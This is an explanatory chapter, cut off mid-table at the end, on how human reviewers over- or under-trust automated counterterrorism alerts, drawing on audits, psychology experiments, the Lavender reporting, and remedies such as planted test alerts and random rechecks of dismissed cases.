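In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI used assessments to find "homegrown violent extremists", people in the United States inspired but not directed by foreign terrorist groups. Such people had carried out more than 20 attacks since September 11, 2001, and in at least six of them the FBI had previously assessed or investigated the attacker. For example, the FBI had looked into and cleared Tamerlan Tsarnaev, the Boston bomber whose watchlist entry misspelled his name. It had also closed its inquiries into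 Omar Mateen two years before he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

The FBI had found weaknesses in its own work after some of these attacks. In 2017 it also reviewed assessments that agents had closed between 2014 and 2016, and identified some in which they might not have adequately examined a potential threat. Field offices were supposed to deal with these cases, but for 18 months they took no adequate action on nearly 40% of them.

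The 40% is a share of the cases that the FBI had already marked as inadequate, not of all its closed assessments. An assessment could also be inadequate because an agent skipped a database search on somebody harmless. The inspector general's criticism does not depend on how many of the people were dangerous, because the FBI could not know that until someone finished the assessments. The audit made seven recommendations, and the FBI agreed with all of them.

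Unlike an inquiry after an attack, the FBI's look-back examined closed cases whether or not an attack had followed, so it could also find careless work that had led to no harm.

### How many similar alerts were rightly closed

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened, and it affects anyone who reads an attacker's file after the attack. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about a historical conflict and estimated the chances of several outcomes. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

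Abedi's file also looks different when read alone than it did among the files MI5 had closed on more than 20,000 people. Two of those people, or about one in 10,000, carried out attacks in spring 2017: Abedi and Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster in March. Spending ten hours on each closed file would take 200,000 hours, or about 150 years for one reviewer working six hours a day.

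This average does not settle whether MI5 should have investigated Abedi, because he was not an average case. He should be compared with other people about whom MI5 received equally worrying intelligence. If there were 50 of them that year and one was planning an attack, each had a 2% chance of being the attacker, four times the threshold in the earlier example. If there were 500, the chance was 0.2%, and closing the case could have been reasonable despite the disastrous outcome.

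The officer's delay in reporting a possible threat is stronger evidence against MI5, because it was a mistake however many similar reports proved harmless.

Studying only successful attacks can also make people with closed files seem more dangerous than active suspects. Anderson points out that active subjects were behind the overwhelming majority of 20 Islamist plots that British authorities had recently foiled, and that investigations into those subjects usually revealed the plots. Foiled plots give a one-sided picture too, because the authorities are more likely to foil plots by people they are already watching. Taken together, the successful attacks and foiled plots support MI5's decision to spend most of its time on active cases, but not its slow treatment of closed ones.

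Agencies seldom publish how many similar alerts they closed correctly. The figure could help terrorists work out what attracts attention and how overloaded investigators are. Often nobody has counted, because no inquiry is held into an alert that leads to nothing. Even a careful count would be uncertain, since someone who has not attacked may still have raised money for a terrorist group, or may have given up a plan that nobody discovered.

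Checking a random sample of closed files would help. The parliamentary committee asked MI5 and the police whether they should briefly investigate a random selection of people whose files had been closed. MI5 and the police objected that each investigation had to be necessary and proportionate, and that surveillance would intrude on people they had no new information about. This is a good objection to new surveillance, but a much weaker one to having a different officer reread a sample of old files. Rereading could show whether the original decision made sense, though not what the person has done since.

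A British trial provides rare evidence about people whose files an agency has closed. MI5 and the police shared information about newly closed, high-risk subjects with local authorities and other public bodies, which added what they knew. Officials expected to find many worrying changes in behaviour. According to Anderson, as of early 2019 they had found enough to consider stepping in, or sending the case back for a new assessment, in only 10 to 20% of cases. The rest showed minimal changes. The trial was small and relied on officials' judgements, so the figures are not an error rate. But it covered people officials considered high-risk, and most closed files belong to people in the low-risk group.

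## Why reviewers trust alerts too much or too little

A reviewer with plenty of time can still misjudge an alert by giving the software too much or too little weight. Psychologists divide automation bias into two errors. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong alert without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a border officer detains a flagged traveller who looks nothing like the suspect's photograph. In an omission error, a person overlooks something because the software did not flag it, as when the officer accepts an obviously forged passport.

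Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert, often because so many earlier ones were false. Advice that reduces one mistake can increase the other. Officers who are told that they trust the system too much may check its matches more carefully, but they may also start to ignore them.

### Errors that an automated aid adds

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that gave them advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map, which happened 100 times over eight short flights.

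Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | — |
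| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Of the students with the aid, only one ignored all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. They did not think the aid was infallible, and guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

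According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better. In the NASA report, they did better on the events the aid missed, but the students with the aid did better across all 100 events. An aid can therefore improve average performance while causing errors that people working alone would rarely make. Average performance is a poor guide in counterterrorism because one missed attacker may matter more than thousands of routine cases.

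The students also had good reason to follow the aid, since 88 of its 94 instructions were right. A reviewer whose alerts are nearly all false will learn a different habit, so the experiment is more relevant to software that is usually right, such as a good face-matching system or a program that summarises calls.

### Ignoring alerts after many false ones

People who receive many false alarms start to respond late or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. This habit works badly. If 10% of alerts are real and a reviewer examines a random 10% of them, nine in ten real threats will go unexamined. If one alert in a thousand is real, a reviewer with the same habit will examine only one alert in a thousand.

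A reviewer who dismisses nearly every alert may be working carefully or may be fatigued. If 999 alerts in 1,000 are false, a reviewer who compares each photograph and then dismisses 999 has done the job well. A tired reviewer who dismisses the same number without looking at the photographs will have an almost identical record, so the agency has to know what each reviewer looked at to tell them apart.

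### Missing threats because they are rare

Rarity also makes people who do look miss more targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

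The volunteers had not become worse at recognising a tool. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they say that something is there. In the terms used for the face-matching experiments, their criterion c rises while their sensitivity d′ stays about the same. The following table assumes a d′ of 3 and a reviewer who sees 1,000 cases, ten of them real:

| Criterion c | Share of real cases missed | Share of innocent cases flagged | Real cases missed | Innocent cases flagged |
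|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 0.7 | 66 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 6 |

The stricter reviewer makes about nine mistakes instead of 67, with 60 fewer false alarms but 2.4 more misses. Being stricter makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad, but it does more harm overall if a miss does more harm than about 25 false alarms.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much more willing to answer "absent" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published the most striking results. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of images, so they provide little direct evidence about threats that are thousands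 of times rarer.

In a large set of data from a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that finding many common items does not keep people alert to an unusual one. Staff at Germany's passenger unit, for example, confirm many matches, but most concern objects or ordinary crime. They could be good at confirming those and still overlook a rare sign of terrorism.

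Judging a booking or a tip is not the same as searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ.

### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published in 2024) tested whether knowing more about AI protects people against automation bias. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

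People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the title suggests, because it counts every changed answer, including those where someone correctly accepted good advice. The upper end of the curve also depends on relatively few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

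Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished good AI advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both percentages are calculated from a total that includes trials with correct advice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

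The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested, which is a sensible basis for trust. The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets also scored much higher than the civilians in the practice rounds (77% against 52%), although the researchers' model adjusts for this. They took part three years after the civilians, when chatbots had already made AI's mistakes familiar.

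Both groups' rejection rates for correct advice, about 44 to 45% of trials, probably overstate their distrust. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and a cadet who then kept that answer had not rejected the advice.

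### Causes of misplaced trust

People under time pressure have less opportunity to check the software, so following it may be their best option. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Hua and colleagues varied only the viewing time in their face-matching experiment and found that people relied on the software more when they had seen the faces briefly. If an agency allows 20 seconds per alert, telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much.

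Seeing a score before the evidence can influence how reviewers interpret the evidence. People tend to start from the first number they see and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The nurse's one-way ticket to Gaziantep may look sinister if her risk score is 92 out of 100, but the reviewer might not notice it if her score is 8. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label stating the supposed answer had a similar effect. Some people who follow a wrong score never open the file. Others look at the contrary evidence without taking it in, or notice it and give it too little weight. Requiring everyone to open the file therefore solves only part of the problem.

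A check can seem independent even though it uses the same data as the alert. A reviewer who opens the nurse's booking and treats her one-way ticket as confirmation counts the ticket twice, because the pattern rule has already used it. Careful reviewers may be especially confident in this mistake because they checked the booking themselves.

Blame and rewards can push reviewers in either direction. After an attack, an inquiry may examine a dismissed alert in detail, whereas an innocent traveller who is questioned may never find out why. A reviewer who would be blamed for a miss, but does not have to carry out the ten-hour follow-up, has good reason to forward almost every alert. The next office then gets more false alerts and may start to ignore them. If a manager instead rewards reviewers for closing alerts quickly, they have a reason to dismiss too many.

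In the experiment described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But how often a target appeared affected their performance more than its reward did. So warning reviewers that a miss would be terrible may not overcome the habit they form by seeing harmless cases all day.

Reviewers get too little feedback to find out whether they trust alerts too much or too little, and the feedback they do get is often one-sided. Investigators may tell a reviewer that a forwarded alert was a false positive, but hardly anyone reports back on a dismissed alert unless there is an attack. Over time, this could teach reviewers that dismissing alerts is safe.

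Giving reviewers feedback on every decision would not necessarily help. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more ready to answer "absent" when they learned after every image whether they had been right, because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. But in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they stretch the category to include milder examples as real ones become rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a real threat and never hears about results could therefore start to find ordinary behaviour suspicious. These experiments don't show which tendency would be stronger in a counterterrorism office.

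### Whether trained staff make the same mistakes

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and risked nothing by being wrong. Tests of professionals suggest that training does not remove the errors. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that the screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Radiologists in another test missed 30% of breast cancers under normal clinical conditions, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images.

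Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how much the rarity of targets affected them. A difference could still exist but be too small for the available studies to detect. The professionals were radiologists and airport screeners, who search images, so the finding may not apply to analysts, who weigh records and reports.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights with misleading or missing automated information. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer who honestly reports having checked an alert may also be misremembering.

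Trained military crews have trusted automated systems too much in some accidents and too little in others. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an automated identification error by Patriot missile systems and a practice of relying on automatic settings contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

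Trained reviewers therefore probably make the same kinds of error as students, but not necessarily at the same rates. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, while the passport staff in the face-matching test did no better than students. None of these experiments tested working counterterrorism analysts on real alerts. An agency that wants to know its own error rate has to measure it with its own staff, software and mix of cases.

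### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation that human review was only a formality concerns Lavender, a system Israel's army used in Gaza to list suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who had spoken to six intelligence officers. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reported that it gave each person a score from 1 to 100.

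One officer said reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They did this despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024). Another officer, quoted by Ednews, handled dozens of targets a day and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

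The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists and that Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, The Conversation reports. The military also said, in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

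Both accounts could be partly true, because the directives set out what analysts had to do, while the officers describe what they say happened. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds some agreement between the accounts and asks whether anyone carried out further analysis after the machine's initial analysis. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But commanders could have both accepted a low level of confidence and allowed hurried checks. Outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out.

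If the officers' figures are right and apply to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. This 90% precision is far higher than in the earlier examples, mainly because militants made up a much larger share of the population. If the software scored all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, its false positive rate was about 0.17%, almost the same as the first figure for SKYNET. A list that is 90% correct would be an excellent start for an investigation, but it has far too many errors to justify killing the people on it.

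At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Such a check would remove the women on the list but almost none of the men who were there by mistake. Spending an hour on each name would give analysts time to examine the original intelligence, and would take 100 of them about two months at six hours a day.

More time alone would not be enough. A review can change the outcome only if the reviewer sees evidence that could contradict the software, has the authority to reject its result, and does so before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, the reviewer's signature shows only that a person was present. The same is true when a police officer confirms a face match by looking only at its score.

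The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers can tell correct alerts from false ones. If 90% of alerts are correct, perfect reviewers would approve 90% of them, but so would reviewers who rejected one in ten at random. Of the alerts the random reviewers approved, 10% would still be wrong.

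## Ways to reduce over-reliance, and how well they work

Warning reviewers that software makes mistakes does little by itself. An agency can instead change what reviewers see before they decide, or check a sample of their decisions afterwards. Researchers have tested many changes to the screen, mostly on volunteers recruited online. They have done fewer experiments on later checks, but they can use statistics to estimate how many mistakes such checks are likely to find.

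### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

One remedy is to have the reviewer examine the evidence and record a decision before seeing the software's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements but missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

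| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | — |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

With forcing, people chose correctly more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of correct choices from about 72% to 67%, because some people rejected good advice.

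On these rough figures, the gain and the loss would cancel out if the AI were wrong about a fifth of the time. Alerts about rare threats are wrong far more often, which favours forcing. But rejecting a correct alert may do much more harm than accepting a false one, so an agency can't give the two kinds of mistake equal weight.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the software's answer works better than a 30-second delay. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who decided first were still misled by the software's wrong answers.

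*To Trust or to Think* reports in its abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but its detailed results only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. However, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that lets its reviewers pick their favourite screen may therefore get the one they over-rely on most.

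Forcing may also help some reviewers more than others. On a stricter measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, people who enjoy difficult thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

However, in a task closer to counterterrorism, judging the risk that psychiatric patients will be violent, three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). The measures failed particularly with people who did not enjoy difficult thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, still lists cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect. Cognitive forcing seems to help on average, but an agency should test it on its own cases before depending on it.

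Reviewers of terrorism alerts know that the software has flagged every case in their queue, so the agency can't completely hide the software's answer from them, but it can hide the score and the reasons for it. If urgent alerts come first, an alert's position partly reveals its score, though shuffling alerts of similar urgency would reduce this problem. Mixing in records that the software did not flag would hide its answer better, but reviewers would then examine people whom nobody had a reason to suspect.

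### When explanations help

An explanation shows how the software reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that raised a tip's score. In theory, reviewers can then spot bad reasoning and reject the answer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explaining an AI's answers helps people make more accurate judgments. The 1,626 participants, who were about as accurate as the AI, judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, so the explanation brought no benefit.

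On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved decisions by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes anyway.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people check an explanation when this takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. In five experiments, 731 people had to choose the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. A simulated AI chose the wrong exit one time in five. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

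The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where finding the way alone was hard. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because participants had to trace each step. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

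The two sets of results are compatible. A line through a wall is obviously wrong, but someone who reads an explanation of a logic problem still has to work through the logic. Most terrorism alerts are more like the logic problem. Suppose an explanation says that the nurse flying to Gaziantep scored high because she bought a one-way ticket, paid cash and booked late. The reviewer can quickly check whether those details are correct, but not whether they mean she is joining an armed group.

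Research on chatbots has found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people given sources were also more confident in their own answers. But the chatbot did not explain how the sources supported what it said, so people had to work that out themselves.

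*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a test of three other measures on 400 people. The researchers showed a permanent warning, highlighted words the AI was unsure of, or had the AI hint at the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some versions they also felt more confident after a poor decision.

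*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that a chatbot that began with "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. But the review of reliance measures lists showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that an extra click or a disclaimer can also slow people down at an important moment. These are easy to add, but a reviewer who clicks through the same box 50 times a day will probably stop reading it. Linking each claim to the passage or record behind it would be more useful because it makes checking easier. It is also the best safeguard against mistakes in AI summaries.

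### What British analysts need to know about a model

Another remedy is to show reviewers how often each type of alert has been right. The screen might show that five of the last 1,000 alerts from a rule became leads, a precision of 0.5%. It should give the counts as well as the percentage, because with only five leads the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied what intelligence staff need to know before they rely on a model. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues spoke to 30 analysts and other officials in interviews and focus groups. The government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work.

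They concluded that analysts should expect to see:

- the model's error rates, or its precision and sensitivity at different thresholds
- where its training data came from
- who built the model and how
- how consistent its results have been in the past

Precision and sensitivity at several thresholds are particularly useful, because a model that produces few false alerts may do so by missing most real cases. Hughes and colleagues suggest reducing the technical details to two measures, accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating used in the assessment for ministers and senior officials. A single rating is not enough for someone reviewing alerts, because it does not show whether the model is more likely to flag innocent people or to miss suspects, and these faults need different checks.

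The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received invented AI findings about election security. The officials examined them more critically than they normally examine other intelligence. They were more willing to trust AI to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. They would have used the findings to start an inquiry, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

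This caution is sensible, but the officials knew researchers were watching them and may have been more careful than usual. By design, the study also excluded tactical decisions and requests for warrants, which are closer to the work of reviewing alerts. It shows what information people want but doesn't show whether having it improves their decisions.

An earlier Turing Institute study recommended matching explanations to the reader's expertise and involving analysts in testing the software, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. The study's lead author, Anna Knack, said that agencies also had to work out how much information about performance would give analysts the right level of trust. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that involving analysts may affect their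 trust. However, people can come to trust a bad model because they helped to design it.

Telling people how accurate a system is can make them rely on it more, as it did in experiments cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). A precision of 0.5% might instead persuade reviewers that they can dismiss every alert. The screen should therefore also show what would distinguish the real cases, such as a confirmed contact with a smuggler.

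The precision figure also depends on the reviewers' decisions. If they wrongly dismiss half the real leads from a rule, the measured precision will be half the true figure, which will encourage them to dismiss more. An agency can correct this only by checking some of the dismissed alerts.

### Planted test alerts

Many airports use threat image projection to measure how well their baggage screeners detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Software inserts a stored picture of a bomb or another weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. The principle is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar screens or inspected factory goods.

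The results can show when people perform poorly as well as which people do. The security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. An agency with similar results could shorten its reviewers' shifts at busy times.

An agency could test its reviewers by planting an invented booking, tip or telephone link among its real alerts. An alert added after the software has run tests only the reviewer, while an invented booking sent through the whole system also tests whether the software flags it. Either way, the agency must reveal the test before an officer acts on it and make sure that the invented details don't match a real person.

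Judging an individual reviewer this way takes a long time. Suppose one alert in 50 is a test and a reviewer handles 2,470 cases a year, as in the earlier estimate for Germany's passenger unit. The reviewer would see 20 tests in about five months. If they caught 18, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range to between 85% and 94% would take 200 tests, or four years. A team of 60 reviewers would see nearly 3,000 tests in a year, enough to estimate the team's performance well.

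*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining results until there are enough for statistical analysis. It also recommends using a large library of test images that represent the threats screeners must find, and accounting for each image's difficulty. Otherwise, a screener who happened to get easy images would look better than a colleague who got hard ones.

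Tests also fail if people can recognise them. Some planted X-ray images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the method. An invented traveller with no past flights and a telephone number nobody has ever called could look just as artificial. Reviewers who notice this would score well on the tests without being any better at finding real threats.

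Planted alerts have the useful side effect of making threats less rare. If one real alert in 1,000 is a true threat, adding one test for every 49 real alerts raises the share of alerts that show a threat, real or planted, from 0.1% to about 2%. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The benefit may disappear if the agency stops planting tests, so a good result from a one-week trial is weak evidence of how reviewers will perform during the rest of the year.

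Tests that use invented cases can measure only how well reviewers detect threats that somebody has thought of. For example, testing reviewers with an invented recruit who buys a one-way ticket to Gaziantep won't show whether they would notice a recruit taking a new route.

### Blind review of a sample

An agency could also use blind review on a mix of forwarded and dismissed alerts. The inspector general recommended blind review for FBI fingerprint examiners. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures with a positive effect, although second opinions are not always blind.

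Comparing the two sets of decisions can also give an estimate of how many leads both reviewers missed. If the first reviewer finds A leads, the second finds B, and C of these are the same, then:

estimated total leads = A × B / C

Suppose two reviewers examine the same 1,000 alerts. The first forwards 40, the second 36, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total number of leads is 40 × 36 / 30, or 48. Together the reviewers found 46 different leads, so they probably missed about two.

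This estimate assumes that everything the two reviewers forwarded was a real lead and that their mistakes are independent. Two people who trained in the same office may overlook the same kind of threat. They would then agree on nearly everything, and the estimate would be too low. A reviewer from another agency might be more independent, but would need access to the data and might not know the local context.

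Blind review takes as much time as the first review, so few agencies could do it for every alert. A random sample is enough to measure how often reviewers disagree. When they do, a third person should examine the case, because disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

### Checking dismissed alerts at random

A random sample of dismissed alerts can show how many leads reviewers are missing. An agency might pick 300 of 100,000 dismissals and have an experienced officer re-examine them. Even if the officer finds no mistakes, a sample this small can't show that reviewers hardly ever miss a lead.

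If the true share of wrong dismissals is r, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is:

chance of finding none = (1 − r)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%. It is roughly three divided by the sample size, or about 1% for a sample of 300. With 100,000 dismissals, a sample with no mistakes is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 missed leads.

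The following table assumes that each check takes half an hour and finds no error:

| Dismissals checked, of 100,000 | Upper limit on missed leads | Hours of work |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | about 1,000 | 150 |
| 3,000 | about 100 | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | about 8 | 15,000 |

If the officer finds one mistake among the 300, the best estimate is about 330 missed leads in all, with an upper limit of about 1,600. One mistake should therefore lead to a larger sample as well as a talk with the reviewer who made it.

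The officer who re-examines the alerts can miss leads too. If the officer notices only 80% of wrong dismissals, then finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit at about 1,200 instead of 1,000. Some mistakes can't be found from the file, for example when the only evidence was a phone call that nobody recorded.

An agency can use its time better by checking more of the dismissals that would matter most if they were wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 dismissed alerts involved a possible attack. If the agency checked a random sample of 300 from this group and found no missed leads, the group would probably contain no more than about 50. This sample wouldn't measure missed leads among the other 95,000, so the agency should still check some of those.

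Finding mistakes is useful only if someone corrects them. After the FBI reviewed its closed assessments, its field offices were slow to correct the mistakes it found. An agency should name the person who has to reopen a wrongly dismissed alert and give that person a deadline.

### Sending results back to reviewers

Reviewers can learn from their decisions only if someone tells them what happened next. The simplest procedure is for investigators to report the result of every forwarded alert, and for the agency to add results from planted alerts and rechecked dismissals, so that reviewers learn about wrongly dismissed alerts as well as false positives.

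Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case can backfire when targets are rare. People can also overreact to a few cases. One participant in the book review task told Bansal and colleagues that they had stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. In the beer review task, another made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time. The AI was right 84% of the time in both tasks, so neither reaction was sensible.

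Reviewers should get combined results for many cases, perhaps every three months. The agency should tell them immediately about a serious mistake and show them their record on similar alerts. Results take time and may stay uncertain, so the agency should record "no evidence found" separately from "mistaken identity".

### Retiring rules that find nothing

A pattern rule that produces only false alerts wastes reviewers' time and gets them used to ignoring other alerts. The agency should record how many alerts and leads each rule produces and how many hours of work it takes. Hughes and colleagues recommend reviewing AI systems regularly and cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time, as new data became less like the data they were trained on.

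Deciding when a rule has failed is harder. In the earlier example, a ten-hour inquiry was worthwhile if the chance of a real threat was above 0.5%. A rule would have to produce about 600 alerts without a real threat before the upper limit on its precision fell to 0.5%. Germany's 83 passenger patterns produced 4,615 cases in 2025, an average of about 56 each. At that rate, a pattern would take almost 11 years to reach 600.

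Few agencies would wait that long. They can instead combine the results of similar rules, or count signs of success that occur more often, such as a false document or a previously unknown contact of a suspect. If a rule finds none of these either, the case for retiring it is much stronger. Before retiring it, the agency should check a sample of its dismissed alerts, because reviewers may have been dismissing them without reading them.

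Retiring a rule could also let through the rare attacker it was written to catch. The agency can reduce this risk by continuing to test the rule on old data and restoring it if a new case fits. It should not keep a rule just because it might work one day, since this is true of almost any rule.

### A combined review procedure

An agency could combine the better-supported measures in this order:

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
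|---:|---|---|
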